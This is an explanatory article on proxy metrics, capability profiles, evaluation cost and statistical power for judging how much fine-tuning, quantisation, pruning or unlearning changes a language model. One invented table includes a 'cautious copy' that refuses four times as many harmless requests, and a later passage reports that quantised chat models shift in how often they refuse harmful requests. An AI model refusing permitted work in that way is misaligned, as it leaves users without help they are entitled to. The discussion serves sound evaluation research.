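# Proxy metrics for measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed after fine-tuning, pruning or unlearning

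## What is being measured, and why proxies are used

Developers often change a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, after that training is finished. They fine-tune the model on a company's documents, compress it to fit on a laptop, or train it to forget something it should not have learned. Someone then has to judge how differently the modified model behaves from the original. Repeating every test that the original went through would answer most of that question, but it takes a lot of time and money. Proxy metrics are quantities that take little computation and are meant to predict what the full evaluation suite would find.

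Suppose a company runs a chat service on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and wants to cut its hardware bill by switching to a 4-bit copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) tested two such copies, made with different rounding methods. Averaged over seven benchmark scores, the copies kept 99.9% and 99.5% of the original's performance. These scores support switching, but the probabilities that the copies assigned to each possible next word or word-piece overlapped with the original's by only about 95% and 96%. Even if each copy's choices are paired with the original's so that they agree as often as possible, the first copy differs from the original at about one position in 22 and the second at about one in 26.

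Neither figure shows whether users will notice the change. One word in 22 could mean only different synonyms and commas, or it could include an occasional wrong date. An older case gives some reason for worry. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the 16-bit Llama2-70B-chat with a 4-bit copy whose accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was within 1% of the original's. When they read the two models' free-form replies side by side, they found that the 4-bit copy followed instructions less reliably. For example, when a prompt asked for only books published after 1980, its list included one from 1954. They chose the examples themselves and call their reading subjective, so this is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, but it does show that they can happen even when exam scores nearly match.

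### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$P_w(y \mid x) = P_w(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P_w(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P_w(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

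Here $w$ stands for the weights, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the reply so far. Any alteration changes $w$, which changes the probabilities.

A decoding method turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment (a low "temperature" makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-k cut-off discards all but the k most likely). Most open-weight models come with recommended sampling settings. Helcig and colleagues note that under those settings, even an unaltered model's benchmark scores vary by about 1% from run to run.

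Greedy decoding and sampling reveal different changes. Suppose the original model gives "is" a probability of 0.41 and "has" 0.40, and the modified model gives them 0.40 and 0.41. Greedy decoding now produces a different word, although the probabilities have barely moved and a user who samples would not notice. If the top token instead falls from 0.95 to 0.70, greedy decoding produces the same word as before, but sampling picks another token in 30% of draws instead of 5%.

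Once the original and altered models' replies differ by a single token, each model computes every later token from a different text, and the replies drift apart for reasons that have little to do with the alteration. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 8-bit copies of three small chat models worded most of their replies differently from the originals, yet showed no significant change in how often they refused. Counting replies whose wording differs would therefore greatly exaggerate the change in behaviour. The common remedy is teacher forcing, in which both models score the same fixed text.

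### What each alteration does to the weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good replies, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies instead of using supplied ones. A reward signal, such as human ratings or a program that checks the result, scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring replies more probable.

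Either form of training can update all the weights or only a small part. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the popular economy version. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the thin side of $B$ and $A$ is 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. But $BA$ can still change every entry of $W$, so a small number of trained values does not by itself mean a small change.

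Distillation is fine-tuning in which a student model is trained to reproduce the output probabilities or internal representations of a more capable teacher model.

Pruning removes weights, either by setting individual ones to zero or by deleting whole rows, columns or layers. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Four bits allow sixteen values, so the software places sixteen points across the range of a small group of weights and, in the simplest method, rounds each weight to the nearest point. If the group runs from −0.8 to 1.2, the points are 2.0/15 ≈ 0.133 apart, and a weight of 0.500 becomes 0.533. This introduces small errors across billions of weights.

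Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data, called the forget set, without changing the model's behaviour on a retain set. Many methods fine-tune the model with an objective that moves its outputs away from the forget set and keeps them stable on the retain set.

Many other changes affect what users get without altering the model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, include better prompts, added tools and a different sampling method among these. Their distinction matches the definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), where a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, and a system is the model plus further components such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. A comparison of two models therefore needs the same prompt, tools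 and decoding settings for both. Otherwise, the effect of a new system prompt could be mistaken for an effect of quantisation.

### Three senses of "changed"

Someone who complains that a model has changed may mean that it can do more or less than before, that it has different habits, or just that it answered a particular question differently last week. The standard terms for abilities and habits are capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it "tends" to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate. Such a system is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so its skills alone would be a poor guide to the result.

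An invented example shows how the three senses differ. A maths quiz has 95 ordinary questions and 5 hard ones, and a second test has 100 harmless requests that sound risky. The table gives results for an original model and three modified copies.

| Model | Ordinary questions right (of 95) | Hard questions right (of 5) | Answer flips against the original | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
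| Original | 75 | 0 | – | 10 |
| Reshuffled copy | 75 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Cautious copy | 75 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Stronger copy | 75 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The reshuffled copy's numbers come from a hypothetical example in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026), in which a model has 75% accuracy before and after quantisation, but 15% of the questions flip from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The copy's ability is unchanged, provided the flips cancel out at every level of difficulty. The cautious copy gives the same quiz answers as the original but refuses four times as many harmless requests. The stronger copy has gained a real ability, with only a sixth as many flips as the reshuffled copy.

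Ability and individual answers are not fully independent, because a new ability has to show up in some answer. But the number of changed answers is a poor guide to how much ability has changed. If the quiz had left out its five hard questions, the stronger copy would have looked identical to the original. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues call the two kinds of measurement "mostly orthogonal". They add that a model's propensities, and with them its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same.

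Some real models behave like the cautious copy. Among the three small chat models that Kaya studied, one 4-bit copy became more willing to go along with harmful requests, another became less willing, and the third showed no significant shift. Three models of 3 to 4 billion weights can't establish a general rate, but the opposite shifts show that 4-bit rounding doesn't always weaken refusal. Propensities not usually considered safety matters can shift too. In tests by Helcig and colleagues, a 4-bit copy of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B solved as many school maths problems as the original but wrote 2.9% more "thinking" tokens, which the operator pays for.

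### Capability metrics and distance metrics

Dutta and colleagues distinguish between capability metrics and distance metrics. A capability metric, such as accuracy or perplexity, grades one model, so comparing two models means grading each separately and subtracting. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a reference text, and lower is better. A distance metric, such as answer flips or KL divergence, measures how much two models' outputs differ on the same inputs, regardless of how good the outputs are.

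The arithmetic of right and wrong answers shows why the choice matters. Let $g$ be the share of questions that the modified model gains and $l$ the share that it loses. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l, \qquad \text{answer flips} = g + l$$

For the reshuffled copy, the change in accuracy is 0 but the flips come to 30%, so an unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out many flips. A low flip count does guarantee a nearly unchanged accuracy on that benchmark, since $|g - l|$ can never exceed $g + l$. Perplexity can also stay the same when a model's predictions change, because higher probabilities on some tokens can offset lower ones on others.

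However, distance metrics don't show whether a change is for better or worse. The stronger copy is 5 flips away from the original, and all 5 are improvements. This hardly matters for compression, where the goal is what Dutta and colleagues call a "drop-in replacement" and any distance counts against the copy. A developer who fine-tunes a model wants it to change, but a single distance combines the intended change with the side effects. In unlearning, the developer wants a large distance on the forget set and none on the retain set. Outside compression, distance is therefore informative mainly on inputs where the developer intended no change.

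### The measures in order of cost

1. The size of the alteration comes cheapest, since it requires no run of either model. It includes the bits per weight, the share of weights that pruning removed, and the compute or data that went into fine-tuning.
2. Distances between output distributions require both models to process the same text, but no answer key and not much text. Helcig and colleagues used 512 samples. The comparison does need the models' probabilities, which the provider of a hosted model may not release.
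3. Changed answers require both models to take a benchmark. The cost is that of measuring accuracy, and anyone who kept the original's individual answers only has to run the modified model.
4. Full capability profiles require a broad set of tests with difficulty ratings. A matching account of propensities comes on top, and for that a person or another model usually has to judge free-form replies.

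Authors disagree about which measures count as proxies. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the word only for measures of the size of the alteration, and treat changed answers as a direct measurement of behaviour. Dutta and colleagues call flips a proxy. Both usages make sense, since a count of flips directly measures behaviour on one benchmark but is only a stand-in for behaviour everywhere else. The wider usage suits the company with the chat service, because most of its users won't be asking multiple-choice questions.

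The main reason to use a proxy is that it takes less compute than a benchmark suite, and the savings grow with the number of candidates. Helcig and colleagues wanted to find the fewest bits that each part of a model can tolerate. Their search covered too many possible copies of the model to run a benchmark suite on each, so they used output distances to guide it. They also chose output distances because these can distinguish copies whose benchmark scores differ by no more than run-to-run noise.

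### Who needs the answer

Engineers who replace a deployed model want the new one to behave like the old one, because users have built habits and software around particular outputs. A changed answer can cause trouble even if it is no worse than the original. Distance metrics suit this purpose, but Dutta and colleagues caution that flips are only a warning and may not lead to degradation that users can see.

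After a model is modified, evaluators have to decide whether its old safety results still hold. Kaya observes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, and that people usually check only their capability. That is the wrong check for a safety evaluator, because refusal is a propensity (what a model tends to do) and capability tests measure what it can do.

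Regulators ask when a modified model has become a new one, with its own legal obligations. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered this question in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They leave the threshold to policymakers but prefer to measure change with capability profiles, because a general-purpose model should count as new when it changes across a wide range of tasks, not when only a few answers change. By that standard, the cautious copy in the table would still be the old model, but a safety evaluator would have to repeat every refusal test on it.

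## Comparing capability profiles before and after the change

A capability profile is a short list of a model's levels, one for each broad ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose computing the distance between the profiles of the original and modified models. They treat this distance as a direct measurement of behavioural change, which proxies that need less computation must predict. If some kind of change doesn't affect the distance, a proxy tuned to match the distance probably won't detect that change either.

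Their profile has four entries. A companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, picked them from a list of 14 abilities with roots in the psychology of human intelligence:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression, mostly of language
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
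- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues consider these four the most relevant to general-purpose models, but they grant that someone else could defend a different selection.

### From item results to a capability level

The levels come from Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method and test battery that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. An ordinary score, such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular easy or hard problem, and is a poor predictor of its results on other maths tests. ADeLe therefore rates how much each question demands of each ability, then estimates the level of demand at which the model begins to fail.

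The ratings follow 18 written rubrics, which describe demand levels from 0 (none) to "5 or above" and give sample questions for each level. A language model applies the rubrics to the battery's 16,108 questions. In one well-known puzzle, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

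The model under test then answers the questions, and the evaluator calculates the share it gets right at each demand level. According to Burden and colleagues, the evaluator first discards every question that demands more of some other ability than the level being studied. For instance, a simple sum hidden in a very difficult text would be a poor test of arithmetic. The model's capability level is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

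With invented results for quantitative and logical reasoning, the calculation looks like this:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, share right | 98% | 92% | 78% | 54% | 34% |
| Modified model, share right | 96% | 82% | 54% | 34% | 18% |

If we draw a straight line between neighbouring points, the original model crosses 50% at level 4.2 and the modified model at level 3.2. Running the battery once also gives the levels for all the other abilities, because every question has a rating on every rubric.

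### Why the levels should predict new results

After rating a new task with the same rubrics, an evaluator can compare its demands with a model's profile. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the model only has level 2. An evaluator could not have predicted or explained this failure from an overall accuracy score.

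To make predictions, they trained an "assessor" for each model, a small program that takes a question's ratings and estimates the chance of a correct answer. These assessors predicted better than ones that used the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in training. Burden and colleagues say the method's AUROC is usually 0.85 or higher. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

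That is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty, but it supports the profile distance less directly. The assessors use all 18 ratings plus one for how easily the answer can be guessed, whereas the profile for regulators keeps only four abilities. The assessors also predict which questions one model will solve, not how its results will differ from those of a modified copy. Pacchiardi and all three colleagues also co-wrote the ADeLe paper. Their distance is a reasonable proposal, but it still needs its own test because they report no before-and-after measurements of altered models.

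### Turning two profiles into one number

Let $C_o$ be the list of levels for the original model and $C_a$ the list for the altered one, each with $n$ entries. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two main ways to measure the distance:

$$d_1(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}| \qquad d_\infty(C_o, C_a) = \max_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

The first, called L1, adds up the sizes of all the changes. The second keeps only the largest. Here is an invented example that uses the reasoning levels from above:

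| | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Learning and abstraction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Modified | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Change | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.0 |

The L1 distance is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.8, the largest single change is 1.0, and the average change is 0.45. As a rough comparison, Burden and colleagues list mean levels of 3.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.44 for its reasoning model o1-mini, a gap of 0.54, so the change in the example would be substantial.

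Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it takes every ability into account and because it adds up over successive alterations. If a developer alters a model twice, passing from $C_o$ to $C_1$ to $C_2$, then

$$d_1(C_o, C_2) = d_1(C_o, C_1) + d_1(C_1, C_2)$$

provided that no ability moves one way in the first step and back in the second. They state this condition, but they also call L1 "uniquely suitable" for tracking sequences of changes, which makes the property sound more dependable than it is.

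Suppose the developer in the example runs a second round of training to repair the loss in reasoning, which raises the reasoning score from 3.2 to 4.0 and changes nothing else. This step has a distance of 0.8, so the running total rises to 2.6. But the final model is now only 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.0 away from the original. A regulator who relied on the running total would record the repair as a further departure from the original. The running total is never less than the direct distance between the original and final models, so it still works as an upper limit.

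The simple remedy is to keep the original model's profile and compare every later version with it directly. The distances then don't need to add up, so the main argument for L1 over other distances is much weaker. The choice of distance then depends on which changes matter. Four drops of 0.45 and a single drop of 1.8 have the same L1 distance, although the first model has become slightly worse at everything and the second has lost a large part of one ability. The largest change distinguishes them (0.45 against 1.8). An evaluator might as well report both the L1 distance and the largest change, since they come from the same profile, along with the direction of each change.

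Adding levels across abilities also assumes that one level means about the same in each of them. Burden and colleagues want to ensure this by tying the scales to human performance, so that about 1 in 1,000 people could solve a question at level 3 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. On such a scale, the drop in reasoning from 4.2 to 3.2 would mean that ten times as many people can solve the hardest questions the model manages now as could solve the hardest it managed before. But confirming a single question at level 5 would take on the order of 100,000 people, so Burden and colleagues expect to extrapolate the upper levels from easier questions. Strong models such as OpenAI's o1, which has a mean level of 5.33, are already in that upper range.

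The number of entries in a profile is a smaller decision, but it can also affect the result. Burden and colleagues measure comprehension separately from expression, and logical reasoning separately from quantitative reasoning, which gives six levels for the four domains. An L1 distance over all six would count language and reasoning twice, so whoever sets a threshold has to fix the number of entries first.

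### The case for profiles over individual answers

As an alternative to capability profiles, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, for instance with CAPA, which scores how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies imply. They give three reasons to prefer profiles, in addition to the legal argument that a general-purpose model should count as new only after a broad change.

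There is evidence that capability levels help to predict results on unfamiliar tasks. A count of changed answers depends heavily on which benchmark supplies the questions. Two models may agree on nearly every history question and differ on a third of the chemistry ones. To describe behaviour in general, an evaluator would need what has been described as an impractically large collection of benchmarks. Profiles depend less on the choice of benchmarks, as long as the demand ratings track difficulty. An alteration that removes a specific piece of knowledge could make some easy questions hard for the model, and the ratings would then no longer track difficulty for the questions that matter.

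Their last reason is convenience. They propose the same four levels for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose, so one set of tests would serve both decisions. That is a sensible reason for a regulator, but it is irrelevant to whether the profile measures change well.

### What four numbers leave out

Pacchiardi and colleagues say a capability profile is designed to ignore narrow changes, and they consider it unsuitable for detecting an alteration that only makes a model better at a few specific tasks. They regard the choice between broad and narrow measures as a matter of values, and recommend question-by-question comparison when a particular domain is the concern.

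Pacchiardi and colleagues mention such cases in their report, namely models fine-tuned to master, or to forget, knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the profile's four domains is a field of knowledge, so a model that has forgotten virology could keep nearly the same profile. ADeLe has five rubrics for knowledge, but Pacchiardi and colleagues leave them out for simplicity, which they say reduces sensitivity only slightly. That may be true for most fine-tuning, but the entire intended effect of unlearning could fall within the part they leave out. Including the five rubrics would help only to a limited extent, because each covers a large branch of knowledge.

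As the authors concede, a profile of capabilities also misses changes of propensity. They suggest adding a propensity profile and leave the details to future work. Three of them have since taken part in such work with *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, which explains why habits need a different kind of scale. More ability never makes a task harder, so the chance of success can follow a simple rising curve:

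$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty, $a$ the steepness, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure. The paper therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \cdot \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Success is now likely only if $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. For example, one question offers a choice of \$10 for certain, \$30 with a 50% chance or \$500 with a 1% chance. The \$30 option is worth the most on average (\$15), but an overcautious model chooses the \$10 and a reckless one chooses the \$500.

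In experiments with six model families pushed towards either extreme of a trait, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. So a propensity profile looks feasible. Using one to measure how much a model has changed would be harder, because the same shift can affect tasks differently. A shift in caution from 0 to 2 spoils performance on a task that requires caution between −3 and 1, but mostly doesn't affect one that allows −3 to 3. The experiments also covered only four fairly mild traits (a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge), and did not include refusal of harmful requests.

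### CapTrack: a wider inventory

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and keep many separate measurements. They study forgetting, which they define broadly as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability. Their suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | One of the tests |
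|---|---|---|
| CAN (ability) | Knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, truthfulness, robustness to new wording, topics and languages | School maths problems in ten languages |
| WILL (default behaviour) | Willingness to answer, completeness, length and style | A long text with the question at the end cut off |
| HOW (execution) | Instructions, output formats, tools, multi-turn conversations, long documents, citations | A maths answer that has to be valid JSON, a format that other software can read |

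They tested seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and trained them further on legal or medical material. They used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the two in sequence. DPO shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and keeps the original model as a reference point. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on three mid-sized models.

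Supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage. When Thede and colleagues matched the amount and type of data, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.7% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on legal material lowered the Llama models' scores for knowledge and skills by 4.3%, but it lowered their multilingual scores by as much as 29.4% and shortened their replies by 35.8%.

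The clearest case of a missed loss is Qwen3-Next, the 80-billion-parameter model, after training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the first two would have seen a small improvement. The multilingual tests also measure plain accuracy, so the developer would have needed broader coverage rather than a different kind of metric. A capability profile could miss the same loss if it included too few questions in the affected languages.

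Many of the other drifts are harder to judge. CapTrack counts shorter replies as forgetting, but a law firm may prefer them, and Thede and colleagues stress that not every drift is harmful. CapTrack also reports scores as percentages of the original model's score, which makes the same loss look smaller in a stronger model. A loss of 4 points is a 5% drop from 80 but a 10% drop from 40. Another language model did the grading for 14 of the 52 metrics. When the researchers swapped in other graders, the measured changes varied by about 1.1 percentage points, so the choice of grader can't explain large drops like the multilingual one, but it might explain very small ones.

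A later alteration can also easily reverse an earlier one. In the Llama models, supervised fine-tuning on legal data lowered the instruction-following score by 13.5%, and subsequent DPO reduced the loss to 1.7%. Adding the sizes of the two steps gives 13.5 + 11.8 = 25.3 points of change, although the model ended up only 1.7 points from where it began. Since developers commonly apply these methods one after the other, the condition under which L1 distances add up will often fail in practice.

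### How averages hide losses

Averaging the differences between the modified model's scores and the original's lets gains offset losses. In the four-ability example, the changes of +0.4, −0.4, 0 and −1.0 have a mean of −0.25, and the first two cancel. If reasoning had stayed the same, the mean change would be zero even though two abilities had each moved by 0.4. L1 avoids this by summing the absolute values of the changes.

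Averages can also hide a loss even when no gains offset it. If one of 28 benchmarks falls by 16.4% and the rest don't change, the mean falls by only 0.6%. Averaging the absolute changes gives the same 0.6%, but reporting the largest change makes the loss visible.

Thede and colleagues found that models with almost no average drift often had substantial losses in particular groups of abilities, especially robustness, default behaviour and multi-turn consistency. They confirmed with a statistical test that the group results differed from the overall averages by more than chance would explain. This is a good reason to look at the groups separately, although it doesn't show that the differences matter to users.

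Burden and colleagues further object to averaging benchmarks because tests differ in difficulty and in how many points a model can get by guessing, and because equal gains may not be equally impressive. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while a rise from 30% to 35% removes one error in fourteen. Capability levels largely avoid these problems because they put all questions on a common scale of difficulty.

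They still allow some cancellation, because each level is based on averages. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model correctly answers 20 more algebra questions at demand level 4 but 20 fewer geometry questions at the same level. Its success rate at that level stays the same, so its reasoning level does too, and L1 doesn't capture a change that a mathematics teacher using the model would notice.

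## What a full re-evaluation costs and how small a change it can detect

A full re-evaluation runs both the original and the modified model on the whole evaluation suite and compares their scores. The cost depends on the suite, and an expensive suite is not necessarily sensitive to small changes. A developer can spend thousands of dollars on agent benchmarks and still be unable to distinguish a two-point drop from chance variation.

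### Where the cost comes from

The number of replies that a developer has to generate is a product:

$$\text{replies} = \text{benchmarks} \times \text{items} \times \text{samples per item} \times \text{models}$$

Running 30 benchmarks of 1,000 items each on 2 models, with 5 samples per item, takes 300,000 replies. Half of them come from the original model, so a developer who kept its answers needs only 150,000 for each modified copy. But there are often many copies. Pythia, a family of open models, came with 2,464 intermediate versions so that researchers could study how training works. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a warning that testing all the versions of a model can cost more than training it.

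The price of a reply depends on its length and on the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices per million output tokens of \$0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and \$75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If each of the 300,000 replies runs to 1,000 tokens, the output costs \$120 at the lower price and \$22,500 at the higher one. Both figures would be about ten times higher for a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers.

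Agents cost far more per item to evaluate, because they work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Kapoor and colleagues paid about \$40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, or \$1.84 per attempt. At that rate, 300,000 attempts would cost about \$550,000. Agent benchmarks are therefore small. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed the costs of seven benchmarks from the same leaderboard, which contain 982 tasks in total. The median costs of one run through each benchmark add up to about \$800, so five runs each for an original and a modified model would cost about \$8,000. Costs vary widely, with a single software task costing anywhere from \$0.08 to \$32.

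Grading free-form work adds to the cost. In PaperBench, an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Hugging Face estimates that running the agent costs about \$8,000 with OpenAI's o1 model, and that grading costs \$1,320 with the smaller o3-mini as judge. With o1 as judge, grading would cost about \$830 per paper, or \$16,600 in total, about twice the cost of running the agent.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, is harder to repeat cheaply. The specialists adapt each prompt to the model's last reply, so old transcripts are only a starting point for testing a modified copy. API prices also leave out engineers' time. Kapoor and colleagues report that, before they built shared software for the task, setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person a week. They also had to throw out one set of results because the agent's software had leaked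 test data to the agent.

A full re-evaluation can still be expensive despite falling token prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on science, maths and programming benchmarks by the prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. But the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. The exact rate of this rise is uncertain because it is based on only a few record-setting models per benchmark. A developer who keeps altering the same open model should benefit from the falling prices, but one who moves to each new leading model may not.

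The amount of reasoning also affects the cost of an evaluation when two models get the same score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort scored the same on its Intelligence Index. Running the index cost about \$1,200 for GPT-5.5 and \$4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7.

### How many items a small change requires

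Suppose that a modified model's accuracy is one point lower than the original's. The difference could be real, or the benchmark might just happen to contain a few more questions that the modified model gets wrong. To find out how many items would settle the matter, give each item +1 if the modified model gains the answer, −1 if it loses it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the change in accuracy $d$. The average of their squares is the share of answer flips $f$, because gains and losses both count as 1 when squared. With $n$ items, the variance of the measured change is therefore

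$$\text{variance} = \frac{f - d^2}{n}$$

Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in $d$. Researchers usually ask for 5% significance (a false alarm in at most 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size). To achieve both, the change has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors in size, which gives

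$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \,(f - d^2)}{d^2}$$

If 10% of answers flip, detecting a one-point change takes 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.0001) / 0.0001, or about 7,800 items.

This calculation assumes that both models answered the same questions and that the developer kept the individual answers. If each model answers its own random selection of questions, the variances of the two scores add. At 70% accuracy, the requirement becomes 7.84 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.0001, or about 33,000 questions per model. Comparing the two models' answers question by question takes fewer than a quarter as many, because a hard question is hard for both models and so luck in the choice of questions mostly cancels out. This comparison isn't possible with only the two published accuracy scores, even if both models answered the same questions.

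The smallest change that a paired comparison can detect, in percentage points, depends on the number of items and the share of flips:

| Items | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With 10% flips, the suite of 30 benchmarks can detect a half-point change in average accuracy because it has 30,000 items in total. A single benchmark of 1,000 items can only detect a change of 2.8 points, which is a problem because the average can hide a loss in one area. Checking the 30 results separately also produces an average of 1.5 false alarms when nothing has changed. If the developer tightens the criterion to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the smallest detectable change on a single benchmark rises to about 4 points.

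More samples per item don't solve the problem, because the formula depends on the number of items. The five samples in the example reduce the error from random decoding, but five answers to one question don't show how the model would answer others.

Small agent benchmarks may be unable to detect any loss. One that Ndzomga analysed has 50 software tasks, so if 10% flip, 5 tasks change result. Even if the modified model went from passing to failing on all five, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, 1 time in 16 (6.25%), which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

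The same arithmetic applies to claims that nothing has changed. If two models have equal accuracy on 1,000 items and 10% of their answers flip, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −2 to +2 points. A short benchmark that finds "no significant change" can therefore miss a loss that many users would care about.

### The noise floor

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model with any randomness will differ from itself on some inputs, so some flips would occur even in an unaltered model and a threshold for change can't be zero. A measure's noise floor is the difference it gives when the original model is compared with itself.

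Sampling is the most obvious source. If a model has a 90% chance of solving an item, two runs will disagree on it 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Let $p$ be the original model's chance of a right answer on an item and $q$ the modified model's. The expected share of flips is the average over all items of

$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)$$

Only the first term reflects a change in the model, while the other two are sampling noise. Comparing the original with itself gives a noise floor, the average of $2p(1 - p)$. If the modified model is about as random as the original, subtracting this floor leaves the average of $(q - p)^2$.

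Suppose that 10% of answers flip between the two models and 8% flip between two runs of the original. The difference, 0.02, is the average across items of the squared change in the chance of a right answer. Its square root is 0.14, so that chance has typically moved by about 14 percentage points per item, up on some items and down on others.

By the same formula, taking five samples per item from each model cuts the sampling noise from 8% to 1.6% but leaves the 2% unchanged. Detecting a one-point change then takes about 2,800 items instead of 7,800. But it also takes 14,000 answers per model, so adding items is a better use of money as long as the benchmark has more of them. Repeats are useful when it has no more items, as with most agent benchmarks. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would have raised the cost of the \$40,000 agent evaluation to about \$320,000.

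Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but not the noise from arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each result rounds back to 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. The order can depend on the batch size (how many requests the computer processes together) and on the kernel (the low-level program that performs the calculation).

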